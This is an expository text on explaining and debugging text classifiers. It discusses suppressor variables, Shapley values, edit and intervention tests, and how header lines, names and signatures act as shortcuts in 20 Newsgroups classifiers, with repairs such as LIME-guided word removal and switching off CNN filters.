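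The marginal version is the right one for checking whether a newsgroup network uses a word, because that is a question about the model. Chen and colleagues recommend it for most explanations of models. How the words came to be correlated does not change this here. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which replaces conditioning on a feature with intervening on it, the result equals the marginal one when a common cause links two features. The software that writes the header line is a common cause of "Posting" and "Host", and deleting one word leaves the other in place.

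### A word that the model uses although it predicts nothing

The reverse case comes from brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal, so the best linear classifier gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, even though the second contains no trace of the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

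The same thing can happen with words. Suppose that every post in sci.space uses "orbit" once in its body, and no post in rec.autos does. Half the posters in each group work for a company called Orbit Ltd, and their signatures add one "orbit" and one "Ltd". A linear classifier counts "orbit", subtracts the count of "Ltd", and chooses sci.space if the result is above 1/2.

| Post | Count of "orbit" | Count of "Ltd" | Class score |
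|---|---|---|---|
| sci.space, company employee | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sci.space, anyone else | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rec.autos, company employee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rec.autos, anyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of post are equally common, the best rule that uses only "orbit" is right 75% of the time. A rule that uses only "Ltd" is right half the time, no better than guessing, because the word is equally common in both groups. The classifier uses both words and makes no mistakes. If we delete "Ltd" from the employee's post about cars, the score rises from 0 to 1 and the classifier assigns the post to sci.space.

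A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the channel without class information twice as much weight as the channel with it. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The same weights are fine for a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface, because the goal there is accurate decoding.

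Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, treat a nonzero score for a suppressor as a fault because, under the definition they adopt, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They derive the score each explanation method gives the suppressor in a two-feature problem with a known best classifier. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, marginal Shapley values and deletion all give it a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The methods that give it zero all use statistics of the training data. One of them, proposed by Haufe and colleagues, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output.

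Conditional Shapley values still give the suppressor a nonzero value. In the employee's post about cars, the marginal values are 0 for "orbit", because one occurrence is average, and −1/2 for "Ltd". The conditional values are −1/4 for each word, because knowing either count alone leaves the expected score at 1/2, while knowing both lowers it to 0.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations with LRP and several other methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such methods "suppressor attributors" and treats the behaviour as a flaw.

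A faithful explanation should mark "Ltd", because the classifier subtracts a point for it and the decision on the employee's post depends on that point. Leaving it out would also hide a weakness, because the classifier would start to put employees' posts about cars in sci.space if the company dropped "Ltd" from its signature. Wilming and colleagues say that a reader of a counterfactual explanation might wrongly conclude that the suppressor correlates with the classifier's decision or even causally influences it. But "Ltd" does influence the decision, and the mistake would be to conclude that the word carries information about the label.

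It is easy to mistake the features that moved a classifier's score for features that are typical of a class, and Wilming and colleagues are right to worry about this. In their example, a pathologist looks for familiar patterns in a heatmap of a tissue image and comes away with a false belief confirmed. Similarly, a reader who sees "Ltd" marked as evidence against sci.space will probably assume that the word is typical of posts about cars. A heatmap needs a caption explaining that its colours show what moved the score. To find out what is typical of a group, readers can count words in the corpus.

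Covariance gets both kinds of exceptional word wrong as a guide to what a model uses:

| Word | Covariance with the output | Marginal Shapley value | Would deleting it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" | 1/4 | 1/2 | Yes |
| "Host" | 1/4 | 0 | No |
| "Ltd", in the employee's post about cars | 0 | −1/2 | Yes |

Exact cases like these are probably rare. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the label. They also acknowledge in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

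### What makes a correlation spurious

Showing that a feature drives a model's decision does not show whether the model should use it. People call a correlation spurious when they think a model should not use it, but researchers have defined the term in different ways.

The strictest definition comes from Gardner and colleagues, who argued in *Competency Problems* in 2021 that in tasks requiring real language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" should not settle whether a review is positive, since the words around it can reverse its meaning. In such a task, each word considered alone should leave all the labels equally likely. This can be tested by comparing the share $\hat p$ of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label with the share $p_0$ expected by chance:

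$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The name "henry" occurs 201 times, with 79.1% of those occurrences in sci.space and about 5% expected there by chance, so $z$ is about 48. The true figure is less extreme because occurrences in the same post or by the same poster are not independent, but the name would clearly fail the test. "Orbit" would also fail, even though a topic classifier should use it. The definition therefore does not suit newsgroups, where word choice is a large part of what defines a topic.

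Eisenstein examined this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), using a small artificial grammar. He showed that some words correlate with the label even though changing them would never change it, while others affect the label but show no correlation with it. The second case occurs in a collection with equal numbers of the reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Adding or removing "not" always reverses the verdict, yet half the reviews with "not" are positive and half are negative. Eisenstein concludes that because nearly every word has some correlation with the label, finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

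Joshi, Pan and He separate two kinds of spurious feature in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Some, such as the punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a good model should ignore them. Others, such as negation, affect the label in ways that depend on context, and even a perfect reader has to use them. The paper describes the difference with two probabilities. Necessity is the probability that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were changed. Sufficiency is the probability that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. Punctuation scores low on both, while negation is often necessary but not sufficient.

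This distinction works better for newsgroups. Changing "henry" to another name would not change what a post is about, so the name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the topic. "Orbit" is relevant but depends on context, since it can also mean an eye socket. However, the label in this corpus records where the author sent the post, which no later edit to the text can change. To apply the probability of necessity or of sufficiency, a person has to judge which group the edited post would belong in.

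None of these definitions mentions a model, so none of them can show whether the network uses "henry".

### Editing the text

The most direct test is to change one word, leave the rest of the post alone and run the network again. Two runs are enough for "Posting" and "Host", because the output stays at 1 without "Host" but falls to 0 without "Posting". Analyzing the original posts could not have shown this, since the two words always appear together in them.

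If an edit changes the output, the network's decision on that post depends on the difference between the two versions. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the decision doesn't depend on that difference, because another word can hide the dependence, as "orbit" did for "henry". To rule that out, a tester has to try the edit in many posts, including some without the competing words.

The result also depends on the replacement word. Changing "henry" to "george" may leave the score almost the same in a network that responds to first names in general. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the network ignores names, when the test shows only that it responds similarly to these two. Deleting the name as well would help to show whether the network responds to names at all.

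Even an edit with an obvious meaning can fail to change a model's output as expected. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit and ran them through GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They measured whether each edit shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word in the expected direction. Deleting a sentence's only sentiment word did so in 77% of pairs, and adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence did so in 70%.

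Editing works least well for a concept spread over many words, such as a hostile tone or the habits of a regular poster. Changing one word at a time may have no effect, because the other words still convey the concept. Rewriting the whole post removes the concept but also changes much else, and any of these changes could affect the classifier's output. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing the rewrite with others that change as many words but keep the concept.

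### Changing the network's internal values

A tester can change a value inside the network instead of the text, for example by setting a filter to zero, as Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze did. This shows whether the decision depended on the filter, but not whether it depended on the word that activated the filter.

The new value should also be one the network could produce by itself. Zero is safe because ReLU gives zero whenever nothing in the post activates a filter. Adding a large amount to a value is riskier because the output may then reflect a state that no post could cause.

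For a concept spread over many words, researchers look for a direction in the representation, the list of numbers that the network has computed for the text. They train a linear classifier to detect the concept from those numbers and take its weights, scaled to length one, as a direction $u$. They then remove whatever part of the representation $p$ lies along it:

$$p' = p - (u^{\top}p)\,u.$$

They repeat this with new classifiers until none can detect the concept. If the network's output then stays the same, the network probably did not use the concept in any form that a linear classifier could find. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT and called it amnesic probing. They found no correlation between how well a classifier could detect a property in the model's representation and how much the model's predictions depended on that property. So a network can represent something,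 such as whether a post has a signature, without using it.

A changed output is harder to interpret, because the direction for one concept can include part of another. Suppose a network has two pooled values, one for space words and one for signatures, and its sci.space score equals the first value, so it does not use signatures. Posts about space have more signatures in this collection, so a separate classifier trained to detect signatures learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), which includes some of the space-word value. A post with the values (3, 0) has 1.8 units along that direction, and removing them leaves (1.92, −1.44). The sci.space score falls from 3 to 1.92, which makes it look as if the network used signatures. The second value also becomes negative, which is impossible in a network with ReLU.

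A control can catch some of these errors. The tester removes a random direction, or one for an unrelated concept, and checks whether the effect is smaller. El Kacemi and colleagues used a similar control to test the fairness penalty that had made their legal classifier's explanations worse, though they changed the training rather than a finished network. The penalty used 38 pairs of opposites to weaken stereotypes about how warm and competent groups of people are. Shuffling the pairs so that they no longer represented warmth or competence made the explanations worse in the same way. The harm therefore came from the general form of the penalty, not from the concept. Without the control, the result would have looked like evidence about how the model used stereotypes.

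Training with a penalty also produces a new model, which may have replaced the concept with something else. Comparing the two models can show whether the task is possible without the concept, but not how much the original model relied on it.

### How much scores can reveal about interventions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on how well relevance scores can predict the results of these tests, all of which require extra runs of the model. Their theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how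 the model behaves near an input or whether it uses a spurious feature.

Two functions of a single input show how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. Because $x$ is the only feature, the method must give it a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x=1$, a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so someone who knows only the score cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall.

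Max-pooling causes a similar problem in the newsgroup network. LRP gives "orbit" the same score whether or not "henry" is present to supply the maximum if "orbit" is deleted. Running the network once more without "orbit" measures the exact effect of deleting it.

The theorem limits what certain attribution scores can reveal, in the worst case, to someone who knows little else about the model. If we know that the model is linear, its marginal Shapley values give the exact effect of setting each feature to its average. Sarpong and Commey therefore summarise the theorem too broadly when they say that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that methods are bound to disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

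Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 116 features inside GPT-2. They computed Shapley values for a probe, a small classifier that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the features, and compared these values with the effect of increasing each feature. With a linear probe, the correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect. For its direction, the correlation was −0.054, which was not significantly different from zero.

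Those numbers are weaker evidence about Shapley values than they seem, because the scores explained the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful". Shapley values are exact for a linear probe, so computation errors cannot have caused the weak correlation. A probe learns which features correlate with sentiment in the data, but GPT-2 need not use those features to predict the next word. A probe could likewise give "Host" a large weight because the word correlates with the label, whether or not the classifier uses it.

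The calculation also nearly guaranteed that the averaged Shapley values would predict direction poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's Shapley values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, which helps explain why they predicted direction better. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did, but still only weakly, with a correlation of 0.144 among the active features.

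Three methods gave fairly similar results for a nonlinear probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but those results predicted the effects on GPT-2 poorly. All three methods described the same probe, so their results could be similar without being accurate for the language model.

The edited sentences gave clearer evidence, because the cause of the change was known. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how often a feature whose activity had changed received a higher score than one whose activity had not. This happened 79% of the time when they had added a clause and 52% of the time when they had deleted the sentiment word, compared with 50% expected by chance. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

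## Headers, names and signatures in newsgroup classifiers, and what removing them shows

The words "Posting" and "Host" come from the header line NNTP-Posting-Host, and they appear in the best-known case of a newsgroup classifier that was accurate for the wrong reasons. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by one of the method's inventors, describes a random forest of 500 decision trees that separated alt.atheism posts from soc.religion.christian posts. The forest classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly, even though the two groups share much of their vocabulary.

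### Atheism, Christianity and a header line

LIME explained one correctly classified atheism post with six words. The three with the largest weights, "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP", all come from the "NNTP-Posting-Host" header line. "Posting" occurs in 21.6% of the training posts, but only two of those posts are from the Christianity group. It occurs in almost 20% of the test posts, and again only two are from that group.

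That makes "Posting" a strong shortcut. The two groups have 717 test posts, 319 of them from atheism. Labeling a post as atheism whenever "Posting" appeared and as Christianity otherwise would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing Christianity.

These counts describe the corpus, so the forest could still have ignored the word. The forest must have used other evidence, because about four fifths of the test posts don't contain "Posting".

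Deleting either of two pairs of header words from the post reverses the forest's decision, which shows that the forest relied on the header line there. According to *LIME*, deleting "Host" and "NNTP" lowers the probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31, as their weights of 0.14 and 0.12 predict. In another run of the same experiment, deleting "Posting" and "Host" raised the probability of Christianity from 0.41 to 0.68. The weights predicted a rise of 0.29, and the actual rise was 0.27.

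That result covers only one post. To test the whole forest, a tester should delete the complete line from every test post that has it, because the three words occur together and different trees may use different ones. Pasting the line into posts about Christianity is at least as informative. If the forest then classifies many of them as atheism, the line can outweigh everything else in a post. Inserting a different header line of similar length would show how much of the change comes from the edit itself.

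Other models learned similar cues. Ribeiro and colleagues found that "Posting", "Host" and "Re" contributed to a prediction by a support vector machine (SVM) that was 94% accurate on the same two groups. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small neural network with the same accuracy, in which "edu" counted towards atheism and "13" towards Christianity.

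None of these models is convolutional. The counts hold for any classifier that receives the complete posts, including a CNN, but a CNN's reliance on the header has to be tested separately. A CNN could depend on the header less than the forest did. Arras and colleagues allowed hyphens inside a token, so if they had kept the headers, "NNTP-Posting-Host" would have been a single token. It would probably have had no word2vec embedding, and the network would have received only zeros in its place. A CNN could also depend on the header more, because many of these networks receive only the first few hundred words of a post, and the header comes first.

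### Classifying posts without their metadata

scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, the guide to the library's loading function, reports how a naive Bayes classifier did before and after the function stripped headers, signatures and quotations. It covers four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual groups.

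| Training posts | Test posts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Stripped | 0.773 |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.770 |

Stripping the test posts lowered the score by 11 points, and training on stripped posts recovered none of the loss. This fits how naive Bayes sets each word's weight, which is from the word's frequency in each group, largely independently of the other words. The header words therefore hadn't stopped the classifier from learning topic words, so it had little more to learn from posts without them.

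A CNN adjusts all its weights together to reduce a single training error. If the header already identifies the group for many posts, the network learns little about topic words from those posts. A CNN might therefore gain more than naive Bayes does from training on stripped posts.

The 11 points also overstate the effect of the shortcut. A header contains the subject line, and a quotation often contains the argument that a short reply is answering. Both are legitimate evidence of the topic. To measure the shortcut alone, a tester would remove only the lines about the sender, the sending machine and the organisation, and the line that introduces each quotation.

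Names are especially hard to remove. In scikit-learn's example with a linear classifier, "keith" and "caltech" are among the five words with the largest average effect for atheism. They match keith@cco.caltech.edu, the address of a poster named Keith Allan Schneider. The address also appears above other people's quotations of his messages. After filtering, neither word is in the top five, and the list begins with "don". This is probably the first part of "don't", which the software splits at the apostrophe, rather than another name. The developers call their filtering "far from perfect" because it uses simple rules to recognise signatures and quotations.

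Three studies that trained CNNs on this corpus removed different parts of the posts:

| Study | Header | Signature | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Poerner and colleagues, hybrid documents | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Removed | Removed | Not mentioned |

None of the three trained on complete headers, so their results cannot show whether a CNN would rely on "Posting", but they do show that names can remain a problem. Poerner and colleagues explained a post in which LRP marked the surname "Kolstad", and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider" among the prominent words for atheism. Two of these names match the poster in the scikit-learn example. If the training posts still contained quotations, the lines introducing them would explain why his name remained.

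### Choosing and cleaning a classifier with LIME

If an explanation has identified a feature that drives the classifier's decisions, removing that feature should change the classifier's behaviour predictably. If the feature is a shortcut, accuracy should fall on posts from the same newsgroups, where the shortcut works, and rise on texts from elsewhere, where it doesn't.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, taken from a web directory and hand-made lists. Their original SVM scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test posts but only 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would score 50%. They trained a second SVM after manually removing many of the words that do not generalise. It scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by newsgroup score alone would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the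 web pages.

The researchers then asked crowd workers to choose between the two SVMs. Each worker saw explanations of both for six posts, with six words per explanation, and decided which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that had done badly on decision trees. The posts were chosen either at random or by a procedure called submodular pick. A hundred workers took part in each of the four conditions.

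Submodular pick looks for a few posts whose explanations together cover the words that matter most across the collection. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$, the importance of the word and the coverage of a set of posts $V$ are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V: |W_{ij}|>0\big]\, I_j.$$

The program starts with no posts and keeps adding the one that increases $c(V)$ the most. A second post with the same explanatory words as the first would add nothing to $c(V)$. Random selection can easily miss a shortcut. "Posting" appears in about a fifth of the posts, so the chance that six random posts all lack it is roughly one in four.

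Workers were good at picking the better SVM in all four conditions. They did much better with submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the greedy method.

The explanations therefore contained useful information, but this is a weak test of whether their scores are accurate. If the researchers had removed "Posting" before training the second SVM, even an explanation with inaccurate scores could not have included the word.

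In a second experiment, crowd workers repaired the original SVM by marking words for deletion. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten explanatory words per post. The researchers trained a new SVM for each worker without the words that worker had marked, then showed each new SVM to five more workers. Their deletions produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under eleven minutes of human work. With submodular pick, the workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the workers selected 174 of them. Accuracy on the web pages improved more with submodular pick than with random posts, though it improved with both. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, so they could not have tailored their deletions to those pages.

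The experiment shows that deleting words people found irrelevant helped the classifier, but not how much of the benefit depended on explaining the SVM instead of counting words. A useful comparison would have been a group of workers who chose which words to delete from a plain list of those most typical of each newsgroup. That list would have included "Posting", and the workers would probably have deleted it.

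Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 27 graduate students about a classifier of wolves and huskies. They had trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same photographs twice, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

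### Switching off filters

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made the same kind of repair to a CNN trained on 863 posts from the atheism and Christianity groups. The CNN had 30 filters, each covering two, three or four words, and received at most 150 words of each post.

For each filter, the researchers made a word cloud of the n-grams that max-pooling had selected in the training posts, with a larger font for a higher filter value. Running LRP backwards from the filter's pooled value would pick out the same n-grams. Ten crowd workers judged whether each cloud belonged to atheism, to Christianity or possibly to either. If the majority disagreed with the class the filter supported in the final layer, the researchers switched the filter off by multiplying its class weights by zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original posts, keeping the filters fixed.

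The experiment used three networks, and the workers' answers switched off an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters. The results resemble those for the SVM:

| Repair | Measure | Newsgroup posts, before and after | Web pages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM retrained without selected words | Accuracy | 94.0%, 88.6% | 57.3%, 69.0% |
| CNN with filters switched off | Macro F1 | 0.853, 0.828 | 0.731, 0.799 |

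The CNN lost 2.5 points on the newsgroups and gained 6.8 on the web pages. The F1 score for atheism web pages rose by about 15 points, from only 0.567. The repair should have helped most here, since the prominent names were mostly evidence for atheism.

Even before the repair, the CNN seems to have done better than the SVM on the web pages, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The CNN's input excluded the headers and signatures, and its pretrained embeddings let it respond to words on the web pages that did not occur in the training posts.

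### Other causes of improvement

The score on the web pages could improve even if the word clouds did not identify the right filters. For example, a network with fewer active filters may overfit less, and overfitting is a risk with only 863 training posts. Switching off 14 random filters and retraining the final layer would test this explanation, but the newsgroup comparison did not include this control.

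In a preliminary experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, had people rate the filters from word clouds, and then disabled the ten best, ten middling or ten worst. Macro F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.676 without the best filters and to 0.710 without the middling ones, and rose to 0.743 without the worst. Since the number of disabled filters was the same each time, the fall from disabling the best ones suggests that people could recognise useful filters from the word clouds. The small gain from disabling the worst is well within the variation between training runs.

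Retraining the final layer could also have changed the balance between the classes, because it changes the class constants as well as the weights. Few atheism web pages would mention Keith Schneider, so a network that relied on his name would tend to assign too many pages to Christianity. A higher constant for atheism might improve the score even if the network still used names. A tester could check this by adjusting only the constants of the original network.

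Some shortcuts may also remain after the repair. If a filter responds to both "atheists" and "Keith", most people will say that its word cloud belongs to atheism, so the filter stays on. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reduce gender bias in an abusive-language detector. They measured how far the false-positive rates for texts that mention men or women differed from the overall rate. After the crowd's repair, this difference rose from 0.232 to 0.303.

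Many filters responded to abusive phrases that mentioned women, so workers reasonably judged them relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every filter that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. The difference fell to 0.205, while macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. A failed repair therefore does not show that the explanation was wrong, since the word clouds could have been accurate even though the voting rule kept the harmful filters.

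The cleaned SVM still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on newsgroup posts. This gap doesn't measure how many shortcuts remain. Surviving names could explain part of it, but web pages also differ from posts in length, style and vocabulary, so even a classifier without shortcuts would probably do worse on them.

### Training against an explanation

Ross and colleagues build the repair into training by penalising a network when it is sensitive to features that people have marked as irrelevant. For training example $n$, let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if someone has marked input $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network minimises

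$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log P_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $P_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises gradients at the marked inputs, and the third keeps the weights small.

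The method worked on handwritten digits with a planted clue. The shade of a grey square in one corner revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, test accuracy was 55%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. The method worked similarly well on a small medical dataset to which they had added measurements of iris flowers.

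For the newsgroup posts, they used find-another-explanation, a procedure that needs no annotations, and did not try marked words. The procedure trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with those marks, and repeats. It is meant to give an expert several accurate models that use different evidence.

On atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from one network to the next but remained mostly sensible. Accuracy mostly stayed high on the training posts but was unstable on the test posts. This suggests that the posts contain several sets of words that fit the training labels, some of which generalise poorly even to later posts from the same groups. These results are not evidence that the method removed the header shortcut, and Ross and colleagues did not test these networks on the religion web pages.

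The gradient penalty would also be imprecise for the one-layer CNN. A word's gradient mainly reflects the filters it activates most strongly in the post, so penalising the gradient at "henry" would weaken the whole filter, including its response to "orbit". In posts where "orbit" activates the filter more strongly than "henry", the gradient at "henry" is already zero and the penalty has no effect. Penalising gradient times input would target the word more precisely, but it would still have no effect in posts where another word activates the filter more strongly.

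With two classes, the penalty has a further weakness. The gradient inside it equals

$$(1-2P_1)\,\frac{\partial (s_1-s_2)}{\partial x},$$

where $P_1$ is the probability of the first class and $s_1-s_2$ is the margin. For a post with a probability of exactly one half, the penalty is zero however sensitive the margin is to the marked word. These are the posts in which a name could most easily tip the decision.

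### Shortcuts in more recent classifiers

Names can also act as shortcuts in larger models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts with a known effect on the outcome. They traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between word positions. These heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Eshuijs and colleagues developed a method that traces such early decisions back to words, and reduced the shortcut's effect by switching off the heads involved.

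In 2020, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested switching off attention heads in BERT, because the model has 768 features before its final layer, too many for people to inspect as word clouds. But a head can have several functions, just as a filter can respond to several kinds of phrase, so a tester should also check what else changes when a head is off.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for shortcuts automatically and then test whether a classifier uses them. Their main experiments use MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. Statistical tests then select patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

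To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. The pattern counts as used if removing it sufficiently lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

BERT used nine of the ten selected patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with this pattern as without it (odds ratio 10.01). This is a real case of the behavior in the invented example, where the model ignored "Host".

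Ravuru and Srivastava's results on sentiment are harder to interpret. They tested 13 word patterns on two sets of film reviews and found that BERT used none of them. They expected this, since words of praise and criticism express the label itself. But their edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so an editor who removed one word of praise had to leave or add other praise. BERT's unchanged output shows that it did not need those particular words, though it could still depend on words of praise in general, just as a newsgroup network might treat "george" like "henry".

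The repairs raised accuracy, but the gains don't confirm each pattern. On a test set built to mislead classifiers that rely on shared words, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the best training method, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by no more than 1.2 points. For comments labelled as toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained only BERT's final layer. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

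When the repair also included the one pattern that had failed the stricter test of use on BERT, the result was 70.7%. The difference of about one point is smaller than the variation between training runs. With a different repair method, a list of ten insulting words gave a better result (69.3%) than the verified patterns (66.0%). An improvement after a repair is therefore weak evidence that every feature on the list was driving the classifier, and editing individual examples is a better test.

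The method would suit newsgroup headers, because a program can easily check whether a post contains "NNTP-Posting-Host". Signatures and the names of known posters would be almost as easy to check for. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method cannot find shortcuts in style or meaning that can't be written as a true-or-false rule about the text. For example, if a regular poster leaves no name but always argues in the same way, that style could still reveal the newsgroup, and neither the stripping function nor a list of patterns would catch it.
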